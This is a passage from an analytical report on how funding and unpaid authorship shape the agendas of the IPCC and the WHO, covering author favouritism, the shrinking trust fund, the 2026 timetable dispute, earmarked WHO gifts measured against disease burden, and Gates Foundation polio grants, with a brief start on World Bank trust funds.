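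Some authors contributed very little. The working groups could ask them to step down, but with only four author meetings, time often ran out. The bureau also worried that removing authors would upset the balance of countries. Junior researchers who had done as much as a lead author often received no credit as authors.

Most of the remedies that Slade and colleagues propose are modest:

- fewer reports in each cycle, with enough time for writing between the two eight-week government reviews
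- direct access to all the literature for every author
- money for computers, software and broadband, since a year's connection can cost less than one flight
- agreements with universities in developing countries to give authors time for the work
- credit for everyone who makes a substantial scientific contribution, and a clear expectation that those who cannot contribute will step down
- software, including AI, to help authors cope with the volume of research and with papers in languages other than English

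Several of these remedies would need money from the IPCC's trust fund, which has been shrinking. Producing fewer reports would save money, but it is also the remedy most likely to change which topics the IPCC covers, because governments would have to decide what to leave out.

### Effects on the literature and the framing

Volunteers have little say over the list of chapters, but within a chapter they choose which studies to discuss and how to present a problem. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), by Hannah Hughes and three colleagues, found that American and British institutions had trained many of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's mitigation report, and that a small number of them regularly published together. A team from dozens of countries may therefore share more assumptions than its nationalities suggest. *Narrowing the climate field* (2017),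 by Hughes and Matthew Paterson, examines the authors' influence on the assessment of mitigation.

The IPCC also affects the literature it reviews. Slade and colleagues cite research by Béatrice Cointe and others on the people who build integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and the climate. Cointe and her co-authors argue that this community has organised much of its work around the scenarios that the IPCC assesses. Some of the many scenarios available for IPCC authors to summarise therefore exist because a report was coming.

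Hughes's work describes who the authors are and how they are connected, and it gives good reasons to expect an effect on framing. But none of the evidence here measures how different a report would be with different authors. Researchers might estimate this by giving the same outline and the same papers to two separately chosen teams, though that would be expensive and require even more volunteers.

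### Whether authors favour their own governments

Crippa and Bayer have measured a narrower effect, on whose comments authors accept. Each working group writes a short summary for policymakers, and governments comment on the draft before approving the final text line by line. Governments sent 4,954 comments on about 40 pages of the sixth assessment's summary on mitigation. Research assistants compared the drafts from before and after the comments and recorded whether the authors had worked each comment into the text and whether they had deleted anything in response. Crippa and Bayer excluded comments that were purely editorial, made several points, referred to several passages or came from the European Union, which left 3,646.

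They then used the summary's references to chapters of the full report to work out who had probably handled each comment. For example, the United States asked why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of electricity production. The figure in question drew on two chapters with 24 authors, of whom three worked at American universities and one at an American national laboratory. The share of academics from the commenting country was therefore 12.5%. The IPCC authors rewrote the caption to explain the difference, so the comment counted as accepted.

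The analysis compares comments on the same passage and adjusts for some countries generally writing more successful comments than others. The predicted chance that a comment was accepted was 43% when none of the relevant authors were academics from the commenting country, and 63% when about a third were. Both predictions are above the overall acceptance rate of 31%, but the difference between them matters more than their level. The chance that a comment led to a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, though the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker.

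Crippa and Bayer studied 42 governments and 152 parts of the summary, and found no relationship between the parts a government commented on and the parts its own scientists had worked on.

Besides favouritism, a country's expertise could explain this result. A country that is strong in research on energy demand will tend to have more authors on that subject. Its ministry may also consult those researchers, or their colleagues, when commenting on the draft. The country's comments on energy demand would then be better than its comments on other passages, and the authors could accept more of them on merit. The analysis controls for general differences between countries and between passages, but not for a country's particular strength in one subject. Crippa and Bayer also control for a comment's length, readability and vocabulary, but none of these shows whether the comment is correct.

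They think the reason is careers. Two thirds of the IPCC authors they surveyed said that the reports influence national research strategies and funding priorities, so an academic may gain when their government's comment draws attention to their field. In support of this, they found no clear effect for authors from ministries, companies and other organisations outside research. But the estimated effect of each additional percentage point of authors was 0.005 for that group and 0.007 for academics. The estimate for non-researchers is less precise but not much smaller, so the contrast between the groups is rather weak evidence for the career explanation.

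Crippa and Bayer also ran a survey experiment. They invited all 1,201 people who wrote the fifth and sixth assessments, and 225 responded. Respondents saw six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment. Half of the comments were attributed to the author's own country and half to a randomly chosen government. In 966 decisions by 167 authors, the acceptance rate was about 54% for foreign comments and about five percentage points lower for home ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nineteen authors from outside research were about 18 points less likely to accept a comment from home, but that group is very small.

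Crippa and Bayer had predicted a different result when they preregistered the experiment. They suggest that authors were more careful because their individual choices were visible, whereas when writing a real report they decide as a team and can point to the full report as justification. That is plausible, though they acknowledge that they thought of it after seeing the result. The result also fits the explanation based on expertise. Each comment had the same wording whichever country's name it carried, so no government could do better by writing a better comment. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias.

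Any favouritism would help countries with many academics on the relevant chapters, such as the United States, Britain and Germany. It would change the wording of the summary that ministers read, and some of those changes may be important, but it wouldn't give a country a new chapter. There is thus at least a tentative estimate of volunteers' effect on comments, while their effect on topics and framing still has to be inferred from the IPCC's procedures and the authors' backgrounds.

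### The trust fund and the technical support units

Governments and a few organisations pay voluntarily into the IPCC's trust fund, and most of the money helps people from developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme provide two senior posts in the secretariat. Because the authors are unpaid, the IPCC costs very little to run. Its annual budget is about $9 million, according to Inside Climate News.

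Contributions vary widely from year to year. The European Union paid 3.1 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2023 and about CHF 40,000 in 2024, according to the IPCC's budget paper (2025). Denmark gave CHF 1.5 million in 2018 and nothing in the following years. France gave CHF 5.5 million in 2018 and nothing until 2023, perhaps because it had paid for several years at once.

The technical support units get most of their support from outside the trust fund. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and in practice the developed country's government hosts and pays for the group's unit. The unit's staff organise the writing, carry out the bureau's decisions and sometimes write parts of the reports. In October 2025 the IPCC listed 12 governments that supported these units, including China, Malaysia, Norway, Pakistan and the United States.

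A unit can also receive earmarked money through the trust fund. The revised budget for 2025 included CHF 904,508 for the mitigation group's unit in Malaysia, from gifts by Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The American gifts dated from 2023 and 2024, while the other four countries all gave in 2025, so the unit had other donors when the American gifts stopped.

Other earmarks are much smaller. Norway gave CHF 17,315 towards a methodology report on short-lived climate pollutants, Canada paid for extra participants at an expert meeting, and a Canadian family foundation supported the IPCC's data centre. Only Norway's gift was for a report on a particular subject, and the Panel had already decided to write it.

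Host governments may have more influence through the units than through the trust fund. For about seven years, they pay the people who arrange meetings, handle the drafts and answer authors' questions. This resembles the position of Canada and France at GPAI, but the IPCC's units follow an outline that all governments have approved and work for a bureau that those governments have elected, and different countries have hosted them in different cycles. Comparing drafts across cycles might help to show whether hosts use this position to promote particular subjects.

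### The American withdrawal and the shortage of money

The United States did not contribute to the trust fund in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other organisations, a year after announcing that it would leave the WHO. The Irish news site Gript reports that the administration called the 66 organisations "a waste of taxpayer dollars".

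The loss of American money leaves the IPCC about $2 million a year short. Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge who has studied the IPCC for years, told Inside Climate News that five or six countries could cover the shortfall by giving less than half a million dollars each. By spring 2026 countries had not done so, and the IPCC was drawing on its reserves.

The United States is not the only cause. Between 2023 and 2024, the European Union's payments fell by more than the American gap, although part of that drop may reflect when the money arrived. The IPCC received a total of CHF 3.8 million in 2025 and spent CHF 6.9 million, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million, according to a fundraising paper by the IPCC (2026).

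The fundraising paper sets out what would happen if income stayed at the 2025 level until 2029.

| Spending plan | Cost, 2026–2029 | Main changes | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | CHF 32.9 million | Meetings in person and full translation into five languages | None by the end of 2028 |
| Significant cuts | CHF 26.2 million | Many meetings online; translation only of summaries and glossaries; half as much for emissions software and data | CHF 3.7 million at the end of 2029 |
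| Severe cuts | CHF 17.4 million | All meetings online; no translation or printing; nothing for emissions software and data | CHF 12.5 million at the end of 2029 |

None of these plans would cancel a report. The severe cuts would reduce spending in 2027 from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million, mostly by ending travel, translation and outreach. This is possible because the IPCC pays only for travel for the people who do the main work. The closest thing to a cut in subject matter is the loss of support for the software and database countries use to calculate their emissions.

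The changes in the 2025 budget were similar. The IPCC moved workshops on diverse knowledge systems, methods of assessment and communication to 2026 and cancelled an expert meeting on emissions inventories. The budget paper does not give a reason for each change, so some may have had nothing to do with money. The secretariat also left a post vacant and cut staff travel. Postponing the workshop on diverse knowledge systems could in principle affect how authors use sources such as Indigenous knowledge, particularly if the workshop takes place after they have written most of the text.

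So far, the shortage seems to have affected participation and timing more than topics. PINA reported that by mid-2026 all three working groups had made progress on their first drafts and work on the methodology reports was continuing. This is only an early result, because the reserves have protected the programme from most of the loss. If they run out before 2029, governments may have to choose between reports. The sixth cycle also suggests that online meetings have drawbacks. The IPCC finished its reports remotely during the pandemic, but Slade and colleagues say that many of the authors' existing difficulties got worse and that active participation fell as the cycle went on.

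### The dispute over dates

The best-known crisis at the IPCC in 2026 was mainly about when to publish the three working group reports, which governments have been arguing over since 2024. The Paris Agreement provides for a "global stocktake" of climate action every five years, and the next one ends at a UN summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

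Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes four timetables still under discussion in Addis Ababa in October. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. The impacts report would follow between July 2028 and April 2029, and the mitigation report between September 2028 and July 2029. The disagreement is therefore over a delay of less than a year for two reports whose outlines everybody has accepted.

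Both sides say they are protecting developing countries. India wants scientists from these countries to have time to participate properly, and Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews that small government teams would struggle to handle. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session quotes a climate envoy from a Pacific island state, who called the delay a "travesty" because island states need the science to save lives. The IPCC could also lose volunteers under a longer timetable. A paper that the chair, Jim Skea, prepared for the session listed outdated literature and the loss of authors among the risks, but Russia considered these risks minimal.

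More money might help some countries take part, but it would not settle the dispute over whether the reports should be ready for the stocktake. That dispute has also made the financial problems worse. A budget has to include the meetings planned for the year, so agreeing to one can mean accepting a timetable. In March 2026, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the sessions, noted that the next budget would need to reflect the expected workload. According to Carbon Brief, Saudi Arabia warned at the same meeting that putting off the timetable could leave the budget unapproved.

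In October, Skea suspended the session after a week of talks, with no timetable and no budget for 2027. In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the dates, which was covered in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026). Without a budget by the end of December, the secretariat would have had to stop paying for authors' meetings and its own daily work. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that the secretariat may not use the money it has until the Panel approves a budget. The organisation had started the year with CHF 14.7 million in the bank, and the immediate danger was a lack of permission to spend.

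Governments met online from 1 to 3 December and reached an agreement early on the 4th. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". Work can continue on all the planned reports, but governments again postponed talks on the timetable, this time until a session in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement optimistic and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

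The December meeting also gave some idea of how fully online sessions would affect participation. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat beforehand about unreliable electricity, poor connections and time zones. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten were able to take part. If the IPCC ever adopts the severe cuts, the governments and authors with the weakest connections will probably lose the most influence, even though the list of reports stays the same.

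### Why a single donor has limited influence

A government that pays into the trust fund usually cannot choose which chapter its money supports. The money goes into a shared account, and most of it pays for participants from other countries to travel. A government that stops paying cannot limit the cut to a chapter it dislikes either. When the American contributions ended, the whole programme had less money, including any parts American officials might have wanted to keep.

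The outline is a second safeguard, because all governments agree on it before the authors start. A donor that wants an extra subject has to persuade the other members. Once it has, it gains little by earmarking money for that subject, because the IPCC is already committed to covering it. The World Bank and the WHO run thousands of activities that donors can fund one at a time, whereas an IPCC cycle has only a handful of reports, each with hundreds of unpaid contributors.

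These arrangements restrain donors better than they restrain governments in general. The Panel needs consensus, so a country can delay a budget or a timetable without contributing any money. Between 1989 and June 2025, Germany gave the trust fund CHF 12.1 million, China CHF 285,320 and Kenya CHF 27,441. China and Kenya were among the countries that resisted the faster timetable, and the Panel has not reached a decision without them in three years of talks.

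## The World Health Organization: earmarked gifts and the burden of disease

Donors to the WHO, the UN's health agency, can usually choose which activity they fund, unlike donors to the IPCC. The WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021. Its members meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which approves a two-year programme budget. The Assembly decides by consensus how to spend members' dues, while donors decide how to spend most of the remaining money. The WHO accounts for the two kinds of money separately, so researchers can compare governments' collective choices with those of individual donors.

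### How the WHO came to depend on donors

In the early 1970s, dues provided about three quarters of the WHO's revenue. *Who pays for cooperation in global health?* (Clinton and Sridhar, 2017) reports that the Assembly voted in 1980 to freeze dues in real terms, so that from the 1982–83 budget they would change only with inflation and exchange rates. In 1993 the Assembly also removed the adjustment for inflation, and dues then lost value every year.

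Some governments did not pay even the frozen amounts. The United States in particular withheld money during the 1980s and 1990s. Most observers took this as a protest against the WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed. If they were right, the United States was using its dues to put pressure on the WHO over one subject.

Voluntary contributions overtook dues in the early 1990s and kept growing. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, built a dataset from the WHO's financial reports and found that the voluntary share of the programme budget rose from 75% in 2010–11 to 88% in 2020–21. They counted money received, which in 2020–21 was $8.0 billion against an approved budget of $5.8 billion, mostly because of the pandemic. Without the extra money, the voluntary share would have been about 84%, so it accounts for roughly a third of the decade's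 increase.

Most of that extra money went to polio eradication and emergency operations. None went to the base budget, which covers the WHO's general priorities across all its offices. That spending was hardly a distortion in itself, since a health agency should spend more on emergencies during a pandemic, and the base budget did not shrink. But the WHO's income could grow by more than a third beyond the approved amount without adding anything to its general work. Donors also pay for most of the base budget, as dues covered only 22% of it in 2022–23.

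Most gifts still have tight conditions. Iwunna and colleagues estimate that money for donor-specified purposes fell only from 91% to 89% of voluntary contributions over the decade. According to the WHO, the share was 87% in 2022–23, while gifts it could spend as it liked made up 6.6%. The rest went to broad themes, such as universal health coverage, within which the WHO had some choice.

In 2020, 90% of voluntary money came from high-income countries and donors based in them. Countries that the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income gave about half as much as lower-middle-income countries, despite having much larger combined economies. The lower-middle-income countries gave mostly to outbreak response and a contingency fund for emergencies. Earmarks can fill funding gaps as well as create them, and these countries may have used theirs to support work that would otherwise have gone short.

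Clinton and Sridhar think it "inevitable" that the WHO rearranged its priorities to suit this money, and say there is "undeniably" a direct link between contributions and its focus. They point out that donors earmarked 93% of voluntary funds in 2014–15 and that most of these funds came from a few donors. This is good evidence that donors could choose topics, but it doesn't show whether they chose different topics than the members would have.

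### Comparing dues with gifts

The most direct test is *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (2008), in which Stuckler, King and colleagues sorted the WHO's budget lines into the three groups that statisticians use for causes of death and illness. They assigned 14 lines to infectious disease, five to non-communicable disease (such as cancer, heart disease and mental illness) and one to injuries and violence. The infectious group also includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, but infections make up about four fifths of it.

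They then compared each group's share of the money with its share of deaths and of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to early death or disability. The WHO allocated 87% of its 2006–07 budget to infectious disease, 12% to non-communicable disease and less than 1% to injuries. A much larger share of donor money than of dues went to infectious disease.

The mismatch score can summarise the difference. Members have never said what percentage of the budget each disease should get, so the table instead uses each group's share of DALYs as the standard. The burden figures come from the WHO's *Deaths and DALYs 2004*, which is slightly newer than the edition Stuckler and colleagues used.

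| | Infectious group | Non-communicable | Injuries | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of DALYs, 2004 | 39.7% | 48.0% | 12.3% | |
| Money from dues, 2006–07 | 61% | 38% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Money from donors, 2006–07 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.51 |
| All money, 2006–07 | 87% | 12% | under 1% | 0.47 |

For the donors' money, the three gaps are 51.3, 40 and 11.3 percentage points. They add up to 102.6, and half of that gives a score of 0.51. This means that about half of the donors' money would have had to move to another group to match the burden, compared with about a fifth of the dues. Measuring the burden by deaths instead of DALYs raises both scores, to 0.60 for donors and 0.30 for dues, but the gap between them stays the same.

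Comparing the donors' money with the dues does not depend on the burden of disease. About 30% of the donors' money would have had to move to match how governments had divided the dues. This comparison is closer to the question of who sets the agenda, because it compares two sets of choices within the same organisation and the same two years.

The dues-funded budget was also skewed towards infectious disease, which received 61% of the money but accounted for about 40% of the DALYs. Yet health ministers had passed more than 40 resolutions on non-communicable diseases in recent decades. Injuries received about 1% of both the dues and the donors' money. Alan Lopez, who had spent 22 years at the WHO, called the money for preventing injuries "virtually non-existent" in a commentary reported by the University of Queensland (2008). Donors cannot be the main reason for that neglect, because member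 governments gave injuries the same small share of their own dues.

### The part of the budget that belongs to no disease

Stuckler and colleagues classed only 56.2% of the 2006–07 budget as spending on infectious disease. Another 7.6% was for non-communicable disease and 0.6% for injuries. The remaining 35.6% paid for work that serves no single disease, such as health information, emergency preparedness, country offices and management. They reached the figure of 87% for infectious disease by assuming that this money was divided among the three categories in the same proportions as the rest.

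The assumption is reasonable, because a management team or a country office may well spend its time on whatever brings in the most money. The descriptions in the WHO's workplans also suggest that the estimate of money for infectious disease was, if anything, too low. But the result doesn't depend on the assumption. If the unclassified money had exactly followed the burden of disease, the overall score would be 0.31 instead of 0.47. If all of it had gone to non-communicable disease and injuries, the score would still be 0.17.

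Some of the classifications are also open to question. Stuckler and colleagues put essential medicines and health technologies in the infectious group, for instance, though people with diabetes or heart disease also need medicines. Keeping unclassified work separate could avoid part of the problem. *Overview of research activities associated with the World Health Organization* did this with a fourth category, "capacity", when it applied the same method to the organisation's research in 2006–07.

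### Africa and the Western Pacific

Stuckler and colleagues also compared two of the WHO's regions in 2004–05. Infectious diseases caused most of the disease burden in the African region, while non-communicable diseases caused most of it in the Western Pacific, which includes China and Australia. If the WHO had allocated money according to need, the two regions should have had very different budgets. The table gives their shares of DALYs and of WHO money. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

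| | Africa: DALYs | Africa: WHO money | Western Pacific: DALYs | Western Pacific: WHO money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious group | 74% | 96% | 21% | 86% |
| Non-communicable | 18% | 3% | 66% | 13% |
| Injuries | 9% | 0% | 14% | 1% |

Infectious diseases' share of the disease burden was 53 percentage points lower in the Western Pacific than in Africa, but their share of the funding was only 10 points lower. The mismatch score is 0.23 for Africa and 0.66 for the Western Pacific.

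This comparison helps answer the objection that some work costs more. A vaccination campaign needs vaccines, vehicles and thousands of workers, while a treaty on tobacco mainly needs officials and lawyers. The WHO could give two diseases equal priority and still spend far more on one of them. But if cost alone explained the regional budgets, work on infectious disease would have to cost about eight times as much per DALY as work on non-communicable disease in Africa, and about 21 times as much in the Western Pacific. It is hard to see why the difference in cost would be so much larger in the Western Pacific.

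Outbreaks may explain part of the mismatch between budgets and need. SARS had spread from China in 2002 and 2003, and avian flu was a serious worry in East Asia when the WHO drew up its 2004–05 budget. Both diseases caused little of the world's disease burden at the time but could have caused much more. The regional figures also combine dues and gifts, so they cannot show who was responsible. They suggest that something other than current need determined the budgets, but they are weaker evidence that donors did.

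Costs may still affect the comparison between dues and gifts. Immunisation and vaccine development received $14.3 million from dues and $512.4 million from donors, about 36 times as much. Donors may have been paying for campaigns while dues paid for the staff who planned them. But immunisation made up only about 30% of donors' spending on infectious disease. Excluding immunisation, about 88% of donors' remaining money still went to infectious disease, so immunisation alone does not explain the pattern.

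### Whether burden is the right standard

Stuckler and colleagues do not argue that a health agency should divide its money exactly in proportion to disease burden. They accept that a disease may deserve money because it could spread quickly or damage an economy, and that general work on health systems is necessary. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the broader idea that research funding should match burden, and uses their study as an example. It says that infectious diseases caused less than 15% of the burden, which overstates the mismatch, because the group that received 87% of the money caused about 40% of the DALYs.

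A disease's burden also doesn't show how much good more spending would do. If a cheap vaccine prevents most deaths from one disease and no affordable treatment exists for another, spending more on the first will save more lives. Some diseases may also already have another large funder. By 2006 the Global Fund was paying for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the Gavi alliance was paying for vaccines in poor countries. But that funding should have made the WHO less inclined to concentrate on infections.

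None of these arguments explains why donors and governments divided their money so differently. If infectious disease was the better use of money in 2006, it was the better use of dues as well as gifts. Either the two groups disagreed about what the WHO should do, or they took account of each other's spending.

### Offsetting with very little money

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Clinton and Sridhar write that in practice the WHO spends its core funds on administration and on programmes that might not have received money from elsewhere. Governments may have given 38% of the dues to non-communicable disease partly because donors were already paying for work on infections. If so, governments cared more about infectious disease than their use of the dues suggests, and the 30-point difference partly reflects their offsetting of donors' choices.

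Governments could not have used the WHO's dues to offset most of the mismatch, because the published percentages imply that donors provided about 87% of the money in the comparison. The overall mismatch score would have been 0.51 if governments had divided the dues exactly as donors divided their gifts, and 0.39 if they had spent every dollar of dues on non-communicable disease and injuries. The actual score was 0.47.

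The donors gave only 8% of their money to non-communicable disease, but their share of the budget was so large that this was probably more than half of all the money for that work. Without their gifts, non-communicable disease would have had a larger share of a much smaller budget. The study therefore shows that the WHO's spending was imbalanced, but not that donors took money away from heart disease or cancer.

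The order of events could help distinguish offsetting from disagreement. Stuckler and colleagues collected budgets going back to 1994–95. If governments moved dues out of infectious disease as donations for it grew, that would suggest offsetting. If the division of dues stayed the same while donations grew, governments probably just had different preferences. The series is hard to extend because the WHO later changed its accounting rules and combined injuries with non-communicable diseases.

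### What the Gates Foundation paid for

In *Who's leading WHO?* (2025), Jonathan Kennedy and Riddhi Thakrar took every grant to the WHO listed on the Gates Foundation's website from 2000 to 2024 and classified it by disease and activity. The 640 grants were worth $5.5 billion, according to BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio*. More than 80% of the money was for infectious diseases. In an earlier version of the research, covering 1998 to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar found that the foundation had earmarked all of its grants.

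*WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives more of the funding amounts.

| Purpose of the grants, 2000–2024 | Amount | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | $3.2 billion | 58% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
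| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer, mostly through vaccines | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Kennedy and Thakrar put the share for non-communicable diseases at under 1%. That figure presumably leaves out cervical cancer, since a virus causes most cases and the cervical cancer grants were largely for vaccines. Grants for cervical cancer and smoking together come to about 2%. Both shares are tiny given that non-communicable diseases cause 74% of deaths worldwide.

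A study of one donor's grants cannot show whether the whole budget is unbalanced. The foundation provided 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. If all other money had matched the members' priorities exactly, a donor of that size could have raised the mismatch score to 0.095 at most. Other donors may also pay for what the foundation leaves out. Kennedy and Thakrar say they do so for health systems, and that the problem arises when no major donor is interested in a subject. They call such a subject a "pocket of poverty". To find these pockets, researchers would have to add up all the donors' grants and the dues for each subject.

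The 9.5% figure could also understate the foundation's influence because it counts only direct grants. Iwunna and colleagues point out that the foundation also gives to Gavi, which gives to the WHO. In 2012, Gavi gave the WHO $92.6 million, and the foundation gave it $271.2 million directly. In Gavi's first years, through 2013, the foundation provided about a quarter of direct donor contributions to Gavi.

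The list of grants is also weak evidence that the foundation influenced the WHO's priorities, since the foundation may have paid for work that the WHO already wanted to do. Polio is the best case for examining this because it accounts for more than half of the money and its history is well known.

### Polio

The World Health Assembly committed itself to eradicating polio in 1988, twelve years before the Gates Foundation existed, so the priority came before the foundation's money. Governments have kept to it, and they reaffirmed their support for a polio-free world at the 2025 Assembly, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *A critical moment for global public health* (2025). The initiative, a partnership that includes the WHO and the foundation, has an interest in presenting this support as strong, but the Assembly's commitment is on record.

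Disease burden is a particularly poor guide to spending on polio, because a programme close to success looks wasteful when judged by the number of people who still fall ill. The WHO estimated that polio killed about 1,000 people in 2004, compared with 424,000 for measles and 889,000 for malaria. But polio was rare because of decades of vaccination, and it would return if countries stopped too early. Eradication would also eventually let countries stop spending money on the disease permanently.

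The members support the goal, but that does not settle how much the WHO should spend on it. According to the People's Health Movement's *AC/VC*, polio had a budget of $902.8 million around 2017, all of it from voluntary contributions. The movement, a network of health activists, objected that a single disease was "awash with funds". Governments had agreed to the goal but left donors to pay for it. In 2022 and 2023, the Gates Foundation provided 56.5% of the WHO's polio funding, so the scale of the work depended heavily on one donor with no vote in the Assembly.

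The foundation probably influenced the size and persistence of the polio programme much more than the decision to have one. Without it, the governments might have paid more themselves, accepted a smaller programme, or given up on eradication. We can't tell which from the grants. The foundation calls polio a "top priority" and says it can take risks that others do not, which suggests its managers believe the programme would have been weaker without them.

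Grants earmarked for polio also paid for staff and facilities that helped with general health work in poor countries, which left that work at risk when the polio programme wound down. In 2017 the Assembly noted "with great concern" how far the WHO relied on these grants, and asked for a plan to protect the organisation's most important assets as the programme ended. A later evaluation found that fragmented and unpredictable funding made this planning difficult. When CIDRAP asked the WHO about its partnership with the foundation, the WHO said that building capacity in one area of health can also help others.

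### Who created the dependence

Kennedy and Thakrar blame governments more than the foundation, writing that governments created the situation by failing for four decades to raise dues in line with the WHO's needs. A foundation spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments have the main responsibility for funding the organisation and that the foundation hopes its own share will shrink.

The history of the freeze supports them. The Assembly adopted it in 1980, and voluntary contributions had become the larger source by the early 1990s, well before the Gates Foundation made its first grant. Many of the governments that held down dues were also large donors, and they could give through earmarks what they had declined to give through dues. In principal-agent terms, they replaced a jointly agreed budget with contracts that each could control alone. It is less clear whether they planned this. Some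 finance ministries may simply have wanted to pay less, and some health or aid ministries may later have found money for particular projects.

Clinton and Sridhar also suggest that donors earmarked money because they did not trust the WHO to spend it well and wanted to monitor the organization more closely. This could be true of many donors, but distrust is hard to distinguish from a wish for influence, since both lead donors to earmark. Iwunna and colleagues note that very few studies have interviewed donors about their motives. In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise dues gradually until they cover half of the base budget, but the effects will take years to appear.

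### The American withdrawal and the cuts

In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Over the previous decade, the country had contributed between $163 million and $816 million a year. Much of this was voluntary, but its dues for 2022–23 were $219.3 million, about 23% of all members' dues. The WHO therefore lost both money for particular projects and money it could have moved between subjects. The Gates Foundation, its second-largest funder in recent years, may now be the largest.

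The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion (21%). Part of the cut was growth it had hoped for, so the new budget was 14% below the previous one (Ravelo, 2025, *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal*). Even the smaller budget was not fully funded, and Think Global Health put the shortfall at nearly $1 billion in 2026. The WHO also reduced the number of departments at its headquarters from 67 to 36.

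Health Policy Watch reported from the 2026 Assembly that about 9% of WHO staff had left by December 2025 and that the organization expected to lose nearly a quarter by mid-2026. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, cites an internal document obtained by Reuters that gives a loss of 2,371 people out of 9,401. In May 2025, China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but the same article says there was no record of any payment 17 months later.

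These totals do not show which subjects lost the most. Ravelo reported that the reductions would affect the entire agency, but the cuts are unlikely to be equal, because donors stopped funding some subjects and kept funding others. The 21% reduction does not include the polio programme or emergency appeals, which are outside the base budget. Both faced other risks, and the United States was one of the polio programme's two main funders, giving $106 million for 2017.

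The clearest figures on emergencies come from the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office, which covers countries from North Africa to Pakistan. In a presentation on the WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027*, the office forecast that voluntary contributions would fall by 27% for the base budget and by 50% for emergencies. It listed emergency supplies, outbreak response, laboratories, work with refugees, health systems and digital health among the areas at risk. These forecasts are for one region, and actual spending may differ.

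Delegates at the Assembly in May 2026 were most worried about the WHO's ability to respond to crises, with a recent Ebola outbreak in mind. Emergency work had been one of the main recipients of the extra money during the pandemic. Donors who give for a particular crisis can stop when it ends, so this part of the budget grows and shrinks faster than the rest.

The loss of American dues will hurt the WHO's work on non-communicable disease more than its work on vaccination if the former still relies on dues as much as it did in 2006–07. The staff cuts have already raised this concern about work on air pollution, a major cause of heart and lung disease. Dikanska (2026), in *How will layoffs at WHO impact the fight against air pollution?*, puts the toll of air pollution at some 6.7 million premature deaths a year. Most departments lost staff, so a smaller air pollution team would not necessarily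 mean that the WHO had given the subject a lower priority than others.

The withdrawal could provide a better test of donor influence than anything published so far. American officials justified it by the WHO's handling of the early pandemic, which had nothing to do with the quality of its work on, say, tuberculosis or tobacco. The WHO publishes its funding by programme on an online budget portal, so researchers could compare programmes that relied heavily on American money in 2024–25 with those that did not, and see how each group had changed by the end of 2027. If the first group shrinks much more, the United States had been determining the scale of the work. If the two groups shrink by similar amounts, the WHO or its other donors will have made up the difference, and the portal should show whether that money came from dues or new earmarks.

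## The World Bank: trust funds, control and cost

The World Bank lends money to governments for development. One of its arms, the International Development Association (IDA), gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, and donor governments refill it every three years. The Bank has more core funding than most international bodies, so it should be better able than the WHO to resist pressure from donors. Its evaluators rate each project, which lets researchers compare earmarked and core-funded work within a single organisation.

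### How a trust fund works

Suppose a government wants to spend $20 million on primary schools in two countries where it has no aid staff. If it adds the money to its IDA contribution, it cannot choose the countries or the subject, because IDA pools the money and allocates most of it according to how well each recipient country performs. If it opens a trust fund instead, it signs an agreement with the Bank that names the purpose. Bank staff then prepare and supervise the projects, using expertise and local contacts that the donor lacks. The donor gets its own reports to show its parliament. *Contractors or Collectives?* (Barder, Ritchie and Rogerson 2019) gives the Bank's fee for a fund of this size as 5%, or $1 million. The Bank's executive board, which represents all member countries, does not usually vote on whether to accept the fund.

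When several donors share a fund, none of them may formally earmark its contribution for one part of the programme. Staff often try to respect donors' wishes anyway, which Reinsberg's interviewees called "notional earmarking". One manager described asking donors which countries they did and did not want to help. A donor that wants a firm restriction has to open its own fund.

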